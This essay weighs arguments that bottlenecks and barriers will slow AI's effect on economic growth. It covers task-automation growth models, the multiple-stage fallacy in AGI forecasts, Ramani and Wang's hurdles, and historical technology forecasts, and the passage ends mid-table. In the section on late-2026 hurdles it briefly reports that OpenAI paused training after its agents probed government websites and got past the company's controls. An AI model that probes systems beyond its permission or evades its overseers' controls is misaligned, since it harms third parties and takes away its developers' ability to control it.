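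Cowen relies on the same record of steady growth. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he writes that large parts of the economy, such as government and universities, will be slow to use AI well. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will still depend on how fast the regulator approves them. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, and says that the world would then look very different after a few decades. An extra half point a year would make people about 16% richer after thirty years than they would have been without AI. Cowen admits that he can't explain why American growth has stayed so close to 2%. An unexplained regularity is some evidence about growth over the next decade, but it is weaker evidence about growth under a technology that might change whatever causes the regularity.

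### Most tasks or all of them

Besiroglu's explanation is that growth depends on the number of people who can work and have ideas, and the population can't grow by more than a few per cent a year. Electricity and computers helped workers but could not replace them, so this limit stayed in place. In his view, AI that could do everything a worker does would remove the limit, because a company can build more computers as fast as it can pay for them.

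Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work this out with two models. In one, output is

Y = A × K^β,

where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much output rises when the stock of machines grows. They use an estimate that implies that doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25%. When an economy doubles both its machines and its research, output then more than doubles as long as β is above 0.68. The extra output pays for still more machines and research, so growth keeps accelerating. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the 25% comes from human researchers in the past, and that the gain would shrink towards nothing if AI multiplied research many times over. Neither side can test this, because nobody has ever increased research effort that fast.

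The other model has no technological progress. Suppose a company can spend about $15,000 to build an AI system that does the work of an average American. That figure is based on the price of computing and a rough estimate of how much computation a brain performs. If people save and invest a fifth of their income, the economy grows by about 30% a year just from building more AI workers. This calculation assumes that software can match the brain's efficiency and that AI can do all of a worker's job, including the physical parts.

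Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. They say many critics name a bottleneck without estimating how much growth it would still allow. That is a fair criticism of Clancy's list and of the longer list of hurdles in The Gradient's essay. It doesn't apply to the two-sector formula, which gives a definite limit for a given elasticity and share of tasks that AI can't do.

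Carl Shulman, a researcher whose work has influenced how people at AI companies think about these questions, says that economists often assume, without noticing, that AI won't be able to do some of the work. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he describes economists who say that even brilliant AI researchers would still need managers, marketers and entrepreneurs. He replies that people do those jobs, so AI that can do every human job can do them too. He says several capable economists who had rejected explosive growth turned out to be assuming that AI would fail at many jobs. His reply is a good argument about what would follow from full automation, but it gives no reason to think that full automation is near.

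Shulman also uses the proves-too-much objection. He says Baumol effects limited the gains from mechanising farming and industry, "and yet now we're hundreds of times richer than we were then". That figure is too high for income per person, which has risen perhaps twentyfold in Britain since 1770, but it is about right for the total output of some countries. He concludes that repeating the process should bring large gains again, and the British record supports him on their size. However, those gains took 250 years, and he expects AI to work much faster. His argument for that speed has to rest on the differences between AI and earlier machines, not on the Industrial Revolution.

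Shulman explains the small effect of computers in a similar way. Until recently they did few of the economy's tasks, and all of them together performed far less computation than the world's human brains. On this view, it is unsurprising that they hardly affected growth, and their small effect is weak evidence about AI that can do most jobs. He takes bottlenecks more seriously when they involve a process that can't be sped up. Nine women can't produce a baby in one month, and a factory might depend on a crystal that takes a fixed number of days to grow. He said he hadn't found a process like this that would delay the whole economy, and he invited people to suggest one. The follow-up period in the Covid-19 vaccine trials is an example from one industry, but it lasted about two months and affected only new medicines.

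### The weak-links model

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford tried to measure how much bottlenecks matter. They call the slowest tasks "weak links". In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. Switching brings no immediate gain, because the two cost the same at that moment. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes bottlenecks severe.

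They used American data going back to 1950 for private business as a whole and for farming, and to 1987 for four other industries. No statistical agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then.

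The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation has gone. In private business, the gap between machines and people is at least 3.6 points a year, but it fell to 0.1 when Jones and Tonetti assumed that automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. The paper is a preliminary draft and its numbers are still changing. The February version, whose abstract Marginal Revolution posted, had a gap of at least 5 points instead of 3.

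In the model, perfecting one part of the economy can bring only small gains. Software is about 2% of American output, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, becoming infinitely good at everything software now does would make the country about 2% richer. If AI became infinitely good at cognitive work worth a third of output, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple at 0.75.

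Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future, letting automation speed up the discovery of ideas and ideas speed up automation.

| | Machines improve as they have in American business | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Projected growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

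The result means only that growth in the model has no upper limit, not that anyone will have an infinite income. The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so it is meant as an extreme case.

This barrier argument is about when very fast growth would arrive. In the model, growth explodes if the number that measures how strongly extra output feeds back into new ideas and better machines is above 1. That number is 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow one, which is close to 1 given how uncertain the inputs are. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually rise to 19% a year if people's share of the tasks kept shrinking towards zero, though the rise would be extremely slow. Two of the leading economists of bottlenecks therefore claim that very fast growth will probably take a long time to arrive, not that bottlenecks rule it out. Citing the Industrial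 Revolution doesn't answer that claim, because the Industrial Revolution took a long time too.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the paper is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to transform growth. He was responding to an earlier version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040. He says an economist could have built the same model ten years ago, because nothing in it is specific to AI. Inventors in the model can't concentrate on the bottleneck tasks, where a new machine would earn the most. AI can't improve itself separately from technology in general. There are no digital workers whose number grows with investment, and the slow growth of human labour is the main limit on output. Coey also questions whether numbers estimated from the past forty years or more will still apply if AI changes how people do research. He adds that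 people often use AI to do a task better rather than handing it over, which could speed up the bottleneck tasks themselves.

These are reasonable complaints, but Coey hasn't shown how much difference they would make, as he acknowledges when he says that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Clancy's reply to the point about inventors also still stands. Businesses have always had a reason to automate whatever was holding them back, and American growth stayed at 2% anyway.

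The two sides still forecast very different growth rates. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) reports that growth reached 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, presumably in a newer version of it. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Growth data may not settle the disagreement for a long time. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them for ever.

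## Forecasts of advanced AI built from lists of barriers

Economists who argue about bottlenecks mostly ask what would follow if AI could do most kinds of work. Other sceptics doubt that AI will get that far soon, and some of them estimate the odds by listing everything that would have to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who graded the driverless-car predictions, did this in 2023 for *transformative AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by which they meant AI that could do nearly all human work at the cost of a human worker or less. They named ten steps that would all have to succeed by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the ten probabilities.

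| Step | Chance, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
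| Regulation doesn't delay AGI past 2043 | 70% |
| Trouble caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and those of avoiding the five possible derailments to about 38%, so most of the pessimism is about technology. The lowest probability is the 16% for bringing running costs down far enough, which by the paper's estimate requires hardware and software together to become about 100,000 times as efficient. Even if that step were certain to succeed, the final forecast would be only 2.5%.

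Nobody can refute a forecast of 0.4% by pointing to one technology that beat the odds, so critics have attacked the method.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He said that Trump had to get through six stages: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each, and

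0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four barriers. If his chance of passing each of the last two had still been 50%, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 25%. Prediction markets put it at 75%, and he won.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, named this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Long shots sometimes win, so Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the estimates for the last two stages. A candidate who has survived scrutiny and won early states is evidently much stronger than he looked the previous August, so his chances in the later stages should be well above one half.

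Silver partly agreed. Morris (2016) reports that he still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he later admitted that his early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his view that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Raising each of the six stages from 50% to 70% would have been enough to give about 12%, which is within that range and about six times the forecast he gave.

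Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes. First, like Silver, they judge a late stage as it looks today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has succeeded. Even people who know this rule rarely adjust far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. Second, they forget that there may be other ways to reach the goal, so that a stage on the list isn't necessary. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% can't give a ten-stage event more than 11%, whatever the event is, and a motivated sceptic can lower the figure further by adding stages.

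### Kaufman's defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's second bad example was a calculation by the software engineer Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the chances of everything that must go right for cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier stages and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society that could scan it would probably have very cheap computers. He saw only one realistic route to revival, so he had no alternatives to leave out. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up before he built the model. The one mistake he admitted was that his first version had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons"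 added up to a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman is right about the mathematics. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and this is true whether or not the events influence one another. One commenter joked that people who doubt it are committing the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

Kaufman also pointed out that businesses constantly use this method to estimate what share of people will finish a series of steps, such as the share of visitors to a shop's website who will buy something. It works well there, and much better than guessing the final share directly. But the shop can measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached each step went on to the next. Nobody can do that for AGI, so a forecaster has to imagine them, which is where Yudkowsky says people go wrong.

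### When stages succeed or fail together

Ten stages with a 60% chance each give 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if they are independent. Suppose instead that the world may be one of two kinds, equally likely. In the easy kind, each stage has a 95% chance of success, and in the hard kind it has 25%. Any single stage still has a 60% chance, because 60% is the average of 95% and 25%. But the chance of passing all ten is

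½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 30%.

The answer is about fifty times higher because success at one stage is evidence that the world is the easy kind. The conditional probabilities rise quickly:

| Stage | Chance of passing, given that all earlier stages succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 to 10 | about 95% each |

Multiplying these numbers gives 30%. Using 60% for all ten stages gives 0.6%, even though 60% is the correct chance for each stage considered on its own. To get the right answer, a forecaster in this example has to write 95% for most of the stages, which can look overconfident to anyone who hasn't followed the reasoning.

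### Whether the AGI forecast avoided these mistakes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed the fallacy in their paper. Sanders told critics that the paper's 46% forecast for chip production would have been far lower if he and Allyn-Feuer had not already assumed success at the earlier steps. So they did condition their estimates, but they may not have done so enough.

Their estimate for chips assumes that the world already has AGI that learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour, and cheap robots for it to operate. Workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so anyone who could supply such machines would have an enormous incentive to build chip factories and power stations. A 46% chance of enough chips therefore seems low. Sanders's best answer is that he and Allyn-Feuer think AGI is unlikely before 2043, so if it does come by then, they expect it to come near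 the end of the period, when there is little time left to build factories or recover from a war. That reasoning is valid, but it means that pessimism about the first steps also lowers the probabilities of the later ones. A reader who is more hopeful about algorithms should therefore raise those later probabilities too.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that several steps were not strictly necessary. He argued that people learn most physical skills within about ten years, so an AI that learned no faster could still learn them by 2043 if it existed soon enough, and that companies can train thousands of copies at once. Sanders agreed that learning speed would not be an obstacle if AGI existed in 2023, but said it would be if AGI arrived around 2038. He doubted that parallel copies would help much when an AI has to learn from events in the real world, as driverless cars do. Whether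 an AGI must learn faster than people, and by how much, therefore depends on when it arrives, so this step is hard to treat as a fixed requirement.

Christiano also argued that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very capable AI could do useful work with today's robots, while weaker AI would need better ones. Efficient software needs fewer chips. He compared the paper's method to saying that the sum of five random quantities has a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, as if each quantity had to be above average. If the quantities are independent and normally distributed, the right answer is 1 in 2. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had avoided that mistake by using conditional probabilities. But conditional probabilities don't solve the problem if the list leaves out the cases in which a step fails and AGI arrives anyway.

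Christiano's main argument against the 16% estimate for running costs was a proves-too-much objection. He understood the paper to assume that a computer needs an enormous number of operations to match a single brain cell. By that reasoning, he said, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone has ever used, yet computers already equal people on many measurable visual tasks. Sanders denied that the estimate depended on simulating neurons precisely, and said that AI was already far better than people at some tasks. Christiano could reasonably ask why the comparison with brains should then hold for whole jobs when it had failed for vision.

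The derailment steps make sense in a forecast with a deadline. War would not make AGI impossible, but it could delay it beyond 2043, and the 70% is the chance that no war does so. Christiano's remaining complaint was that the list included things that might slow AI down but nothing comparable that might speed it up.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that getting above 10% seemed to require unreasonably high probabilities, but ten steps averaging just under 80% are enough. Changing the five technical steps to 90%, 80%, 60%, 80% and 70% and leaving the derailment probabilities unchanged raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 9%. Sanders asked Christiano for his own ten numbers, and Christiano said he couldn't give them because he didn't know exactly what several of the steps meant.

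The forecast probably didn't condition each step's probability enough on the success of earlier steps, and it treated faster learning, and perhaps better robots, as more necessary than they are. It can still be right that transformative AGI is unlikely by 2043, because its definition of transformative AGI is so demanding. Sanders said he would have given higher odds for AI that doubled the size of the world economy, and that he expected AI to change human life and work enormously over the next few decades. The 0.4% estimate is not evidence that AI will change little.

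### Ramani and Wang's hurdles in late 2026

Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, also built their 2023 essay in The Gradient around a list of barriers, but they gave no probabilities or dates. They argued that AI is unlikely to push growth in income per person above 3% a year in the world's leading economy, which no earlier invention has done. Three years later, only one of the barriers they named has clearly been overcome.

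| Subject | What Ramani and Wang wrote in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Another tenfold increase in computing would take hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware | Passed |
| Data | High-quality text may run out by 2026 | Undecided |
| Robotics | Progress lags far behind progress in language | Standing |
| Reliability | AI struggles with rare situations and high stakes | Standing |
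| Regulation | The law already keeps AI out of much of the economy | Undecided |
| Adoption | Institutions are slow to use technology that already works | Undecided |
| Growth | No earlier technology has broken the 3% barrier | Standing |

Companies overcame the barrier of training cost partly by paying and partly by changing their methods. Ramani and Wang relied on the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had called another tenfold increase "not practical". But SemiAnalysis was writing about *dense* models, in which every part of the network works on every word, and according to its title, the article was about how GPT-4 would get past the limit. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took more than ten times as much computing to train as GPT-4. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the four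 companies' planned investment is 77% above the previous year's. Ramani and Wang also saw a sign of this barrier in OpenAI being in no hurry to train GPT-5, but OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

Researchers made the prediction about data by comparing the stock of good text with how fast companies were using it, and later widened the range to 2026–2032. AI developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to its September 2026 figures, so there is no sign yet of a shortage. But such practice works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody yet knows how well it can replace text in fields such as management or teaching.

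For robotics, Ramani and Wang gave the example of tying shoelaces, which a two-armed Google DeepMind robot did in a laboratory demonstration in 2024. The larger barrier remains mostly in place. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, roughly as many as in each of the three years before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. When 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in 2025, it planned for its staff to operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. Sanders argued in 2023 that if robots lacked only intelligence, companies could already be hiring people in poor countries to operate them remotely, but hardly any do. This suggests that robots' bodies are a barrier as well as their software.

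Reliability has improved a great deal without reaching the level that many jobs require. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave GPT-4 about three and a half minutes. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours, close to the longest its tests can measure. But a worker who fails half the time needs a great deal of checking. Suppose, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, that a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. If it completes half of all 16-hour tasks, it will complete 80% of tasks that take about

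16 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 5 hours,

and 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Regulation is hard to judge because older rules still apply, while governments have been slower to restrict AI itself. Ramani and Wang quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that AI was already illegal for most of the economy, and licences for doctors and lawyers are still in place. But the European Union has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The sharpest interruption of 2026 came from a company, OpenAI, which paused training of its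 latest models after its agents probed government websites, as the Associated Press reported in September. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for this kind of disruption in their table, though a pause of a few months would make little difference to a forecast about 2043.

Firms have adopted AI faster than they have profited from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were putting AI agents into wide use, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The gains may come once firms have reorganised, as they did with electric motors, or they may be small.

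The American economy grew by about 2% in 2025, so output per person grew by less than 3%. Growth is the outcome Ramani and Wang predicted, so it is the best test of their conclusion but not a separate barrier. So far they have been right. Programming, where AI is strongest, shows how gains in activity can shrink before they reach final output. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but programmers released only 30% more software, and downloads did not rise to match.

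Ramani and Wang argued that "the hurdles to AI progress are stronger together than they are apart". Their economic reasoning is the same as in the two-sector calculation. If robots stay poor, excellent writing software can raise output only by a limited amount. They also called solving all the hurdles a "combinatorially harder problem" than solving some of them, but this is much less certain, because overcoming one hurdle can make others easier to overcome. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing, and greater reliability makes firms more willing to adopt them. Progress can also create new hurdles. OpenAI paused its training in 2026 because its agents had become capable enough to get past its controls. Forecasters therefore can't assume that success at one stage always improves the odds at the next.

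Ramani and Wang most often heard the reply that AI would soon automate AI research, and that the resulting intelligence would remove the other barriers. They answered that the same barriers apply to automating research. Sanders also thought that his main disagreement with Christiano was over how fast AI would improve itself. The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

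### Protein folding and the difficulty of designing minds

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technologist, proposed a mathematical barrier. He argued in 2014 that an AI could not quickly improve itself to a godlike level, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. Chemists have been simulating molecules on computers since the 1950s, and the work is still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take four times as long when the problem doubles in size. Naam added that the difficulty of some important cases of protein folding grows exponentially. Gwern quotes the argument at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

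Naam then assumed that designing intelligence is a problem of the milder kind, where a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, which is too pessimistic on his own assumptions. If the team has an intelligence of 1 and does 4 units of work to build an AI with an intelligence of 2, that AI can do 8 units in the same time and build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8. The 70% figure follows only if the AI gets a quarter of the time its builders had.

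In a second post, Naam presented a reader's calculations for several levels of difficulty, and almost all of them levelled off. For the case above, each generation's intelligence is twice the square root of the one before:

1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7, …

The series approaches 4 and never passes it, so Naam was right that improvement of this kind levels off. But as he acknowledged, the calculations counted only the hardware improvements that the AI itself brought about. And if intelligence means ability at AI research, four times the ability of an entire research team would still be a large change.

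Gwern's main objection is that the difficulty of solving every case of a problem exactly is weak evidence of how well anyone can approximately solve the cases that matter. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, although the problem is a standard example of one that seems to become hopeless as it grows. Gwern also notes that Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft executive, defended a similar argument about hard problems while praising computers' success at chess and Go, which are hard in the same technical sense.

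Protein folding became a test case in this dispute. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had tried for fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed every rival in a blind test. Jumper and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was less than the width of a carbon atom, about a third of the next-best method's. DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

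AlphaFold 2 learned from the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins that laboratories had worked out over several decades, and from how related proteins differ between species. It did not simulate the physics, and it predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain gets there. It is much less useful for proteins that move between several shapes or have no fixed shape, and it doesn't reliably show what a single mutation will do. Drug companies still need laboratory work and clinical trials, so they still take years to turn a known structure into a medicine.

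Naam's statement about complexity is still correct, since nobody has found a fast way to fold every possible chain exactly. But AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample to the inference from "exponentially hard in general" to "little practical progress soon". This doesn't mean that designing better AI is easy, because DeepMind had a large public collection of solved examples to learn from, and nobody has a comparable collection of minds more intelligent than people.

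### Would the same objections have predicted today's AI?

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies the proves-too-much objection to arguments like these in general. He gives about 60% odds that AI will cause an explosion of research and growth well above 10% a year. After answering a long list of doubts about data, cost, regulation and markets, he asks the reader, "if I'd bought these objections, would I have predicted current AI capabilities"? He thinks that if sceptics had relied on today's arguments in the past, their forecasts would have been even further off.

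The comparison is good in some respects, because the test case is the same technology a few years earlier and so doesn't depend on an analogy between, say, aeroplanes and computers. The objection is also strong against some of the doubts on the blogger's list. If a language model can only repeat patterns in its training text, as the phrase "stochastic parrot" suggests, it should not produce new mathematical proofs, and he points out that it has. People who thought in 2023 that cost would prevent a further tenfold increase in computing were proved wrong within about two years.

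But much of the list isn't about capabilities. Someone who accepted every economic argument in The Gradient in 2023 could have correctly predicted today's models and still expected growth to stay near 2%, as it has. Progress in models doesn't disprove that view, because it concerns bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy. The blogger partly accepts this, since he expects research to speed up far more than the economy. He relies on robots, simulations and a vast number of AI researchers to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, but past results on AI benchmarks don't show whether they will.

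Ramani and Wang also cite research on financial markets by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who reason that if investors expected AI to make everyone much richer or to kill them, they would save less and real interest rates would rise, but rates were low. This argument does not rely on a barrier, so progress in AI does not show that it is unreliable. The blogger instead responds with cases in which markets misjudged something large, such as Covid-19 and solar power. Two such cases are weak evidence without a count of how often markets were right.

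One reader challenged the blogger to bet, arguing that a bet makes people say exactly what they believe. The blogger offered to bet that the United States would have economic growth above 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. The reader thought this was timid, because the blogger had said that companies could run 25 times as many AI models each year as the year before, a 95-trillion-fold increase over ten years. He had also put 60% odds on the kind of growth in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years. The blogger answered that the 95 trillion figure only illustrated exponential growth, and that he put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below one half.

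His offer was consistent with his forecast, since an even bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the odds at 60%. But the challenge revealed that he was much less confident about the next few years than about the next fifteen, which his post had left vague. Another reader warned that a single year was a poor test, because an economy can bounce back from a recession, and suggested betting on average growth over ten years. The blogger said that the United States had not grown by 10% in a year since the Great Depression. In fact, it grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, when the war put idle workers and factories to use, so a single year above 10% wouldn't have to involve AI. A ten-year average above 5% would be much harder to explain without AI, but that bet would take a decade to settle.

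## How the cases compare and how much they should count

Objectors usually cite one past technology at a time. The table compares fourteen cases, including several that objectors tend to leave out. Rows that name no critic give the argument that turned out to matter.

| Technology | Kind of barrier | Argument against it | Was the premise right? | How long the barrier lasted | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
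| Steamships to New York | Physical limit | A ship can't carry enough coal (Lardner, 1836) | No. A larger ship can go further on its own coal | Under 2 years | A well-designed ship |
| Aeroplanes | Physical limit, missing component | Known materials and engines can't carry people far (Newcomb, 1903) | No. His law applied only to unchanged designs | 8 weeks to a first flight, 2 years to a 24-mile one | Better wings and control, a petrol engine |
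| Moon rockets | Physical limit | No fuel holds enough energy (Bickerton, 1926) | No. The fuel doesn't have to escape | 33 years | Large military rockets |
| Atomic energy | Missing component | Splitting atoms uses more energy than it releases (Rutherford, 1933) | Yes, until 1938 | 9 years to a chain reaction | The discovery of fission |
| Atomic bomb | Cost | It would take a whole country's effort (Bohr, 1939) | Partly. It took 0.4% of American output at its peak | 6 years | A war budget, and a smaller bomb than expected |
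| Finer chip features | Physical limit | Light can't print below 1.44 micrometres (late 1970s) | No. Lenses and factories improved | No visible delay | Better lenses, coatings and control |
| Faster processor clocks | Physical limit | Power use will rise steeply (Taur, 2002) | Yes | Standing since the mid-2000s | Nothing |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Waiting time | The usual stages take about ten years | No. They could overlap | 11 months | Public money, parallel work, earlier research |
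| HIV vaccine | Missing component | The virus changes too fast for ordinary antibodies | Yes | Standing since the 1980s | Nothing yet |
| Fusion power | Missing component, cost | Nobody can control a hot plasma well enough | Yes | Standing since the 1950s | Nothing yet |
| Electricity too cheap to meter | Cost | Fuel is only a small part of the bill (1954) | Yes | Standing since 1954 | Nothing |
| Supersonic flights over US land | Rule, cost | Residents won't put up with the booms | Yes | Standing since 1973 | The FAA proposed a new rule in 2026 |
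| Electric motors in factories | Cost | Working steam factories aren't worth replacing | Yes, for decades | About 35 years to half of factory power | Cheaper electricity, new buildings |
| Driverless taxis | Missing component, waiting time | Traffic is full of rare situations | Yes, for decades | 80 years from a 1940 forecast | Better software, years of road testing |

### What the barriers that fell had in common

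The kind of barrier is a poor guide to how long it will last. Lardner's coal limit and the limit on clock speeds both came from physics, but the coal limit lasted less than two years, while clock speeds have barely risen in twenty years.

A more useful question is what the critic has taken as fixed. The lithographers of the 1970s put the lenses of the day into a correct formula, but lens makers were already competing to build better ones. Bohr was thinking of what countries spent on physics in peacetime, and the war changed that. By contrast, the leakage that stopped clock speeds from rising depends on temperature, which chip makers can't do much about in an ordinary computer.

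Barriers also fell sooner when there were several ways round them. The Manhattan Project could enrich uranium or make plutonium, and the world needed only one of the many Covid-19 vaccines to work. But alternatives help only if they can fail independently, and most HIV vaccines failed for much the same reason.

Total waiting time fell when waits could overlap, as they could with Covid-19 vaccines but not with the series of injections that HIV researchers are designing.

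These patterns come from a small number of cases whose outcomes are already known, so some of them may be accidental. Two cases don't fit the patterns. In 1933 there was no known way round the barrier to atomic energy, but a discovery led to it within a decade. Fusion researchers have pursued both magnets and lasers for decades and still have no power station.

### Why famous cases mislead

Newcomb is famous for doubting aeroplanes because aeroplanes became important. People who doubted technologies that never came were right, but hardly anyone remembers them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, lists some of their worst forecasts, including human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for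 mining.

This selection effect can be very large. Suppose critics doubt 1,000 technologies and are right about 900. If people remember half of the mistaken doubts and 1% of the correct ones, they remember 50 mistaken doubts and 9 correct ones. About 85% of the doubts they remember were mistaken, even though only 10% of all the doubts were. These numbers are invented, but someone working from a collection of famous mistakes can't rule out similar ones.

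People also remember failed optimists selectively. If one person cites the Wright brothers to show that experts are too timid, another can ask what happened to flying cars. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about whether anyone can predict the distant future work this way, with people who think it is possible listing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing failures.

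Even a single case can support either side, depending on which milestone one picks. The first airplane flight came eight weeks after Newcomb's 1903 article, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic came after sixteen years, and regular transatlantic passenger flights began after thirty-six. An objector can cite the eight weeks, while a critic of the objection can cite the thirty-six years.

Physics alone, without history, doesn't show when a technology will arrive. In the 1920s, the measured masses of atoms were a much better guide to the power of a nuclear bomb than the slow improvement of ordinary explosives, but they didn't show when anyone would build one. Rutherford knew how much energy atoms held, and his doubts were about getting it out. Forecasting a date requires some knowledge of how long such problems usually take to solve. A few chosen examples can't supply that, because they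 show that barrier arguments sometimes fail but not how often.

### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

To find out how often forecasts come true, someone has to take a set of them written before the outcomes were known and score every one. The result is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases.

Richard Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored a large collection of forecasts that gave dates, drawn from many sources. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020.

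| Study | Sample | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
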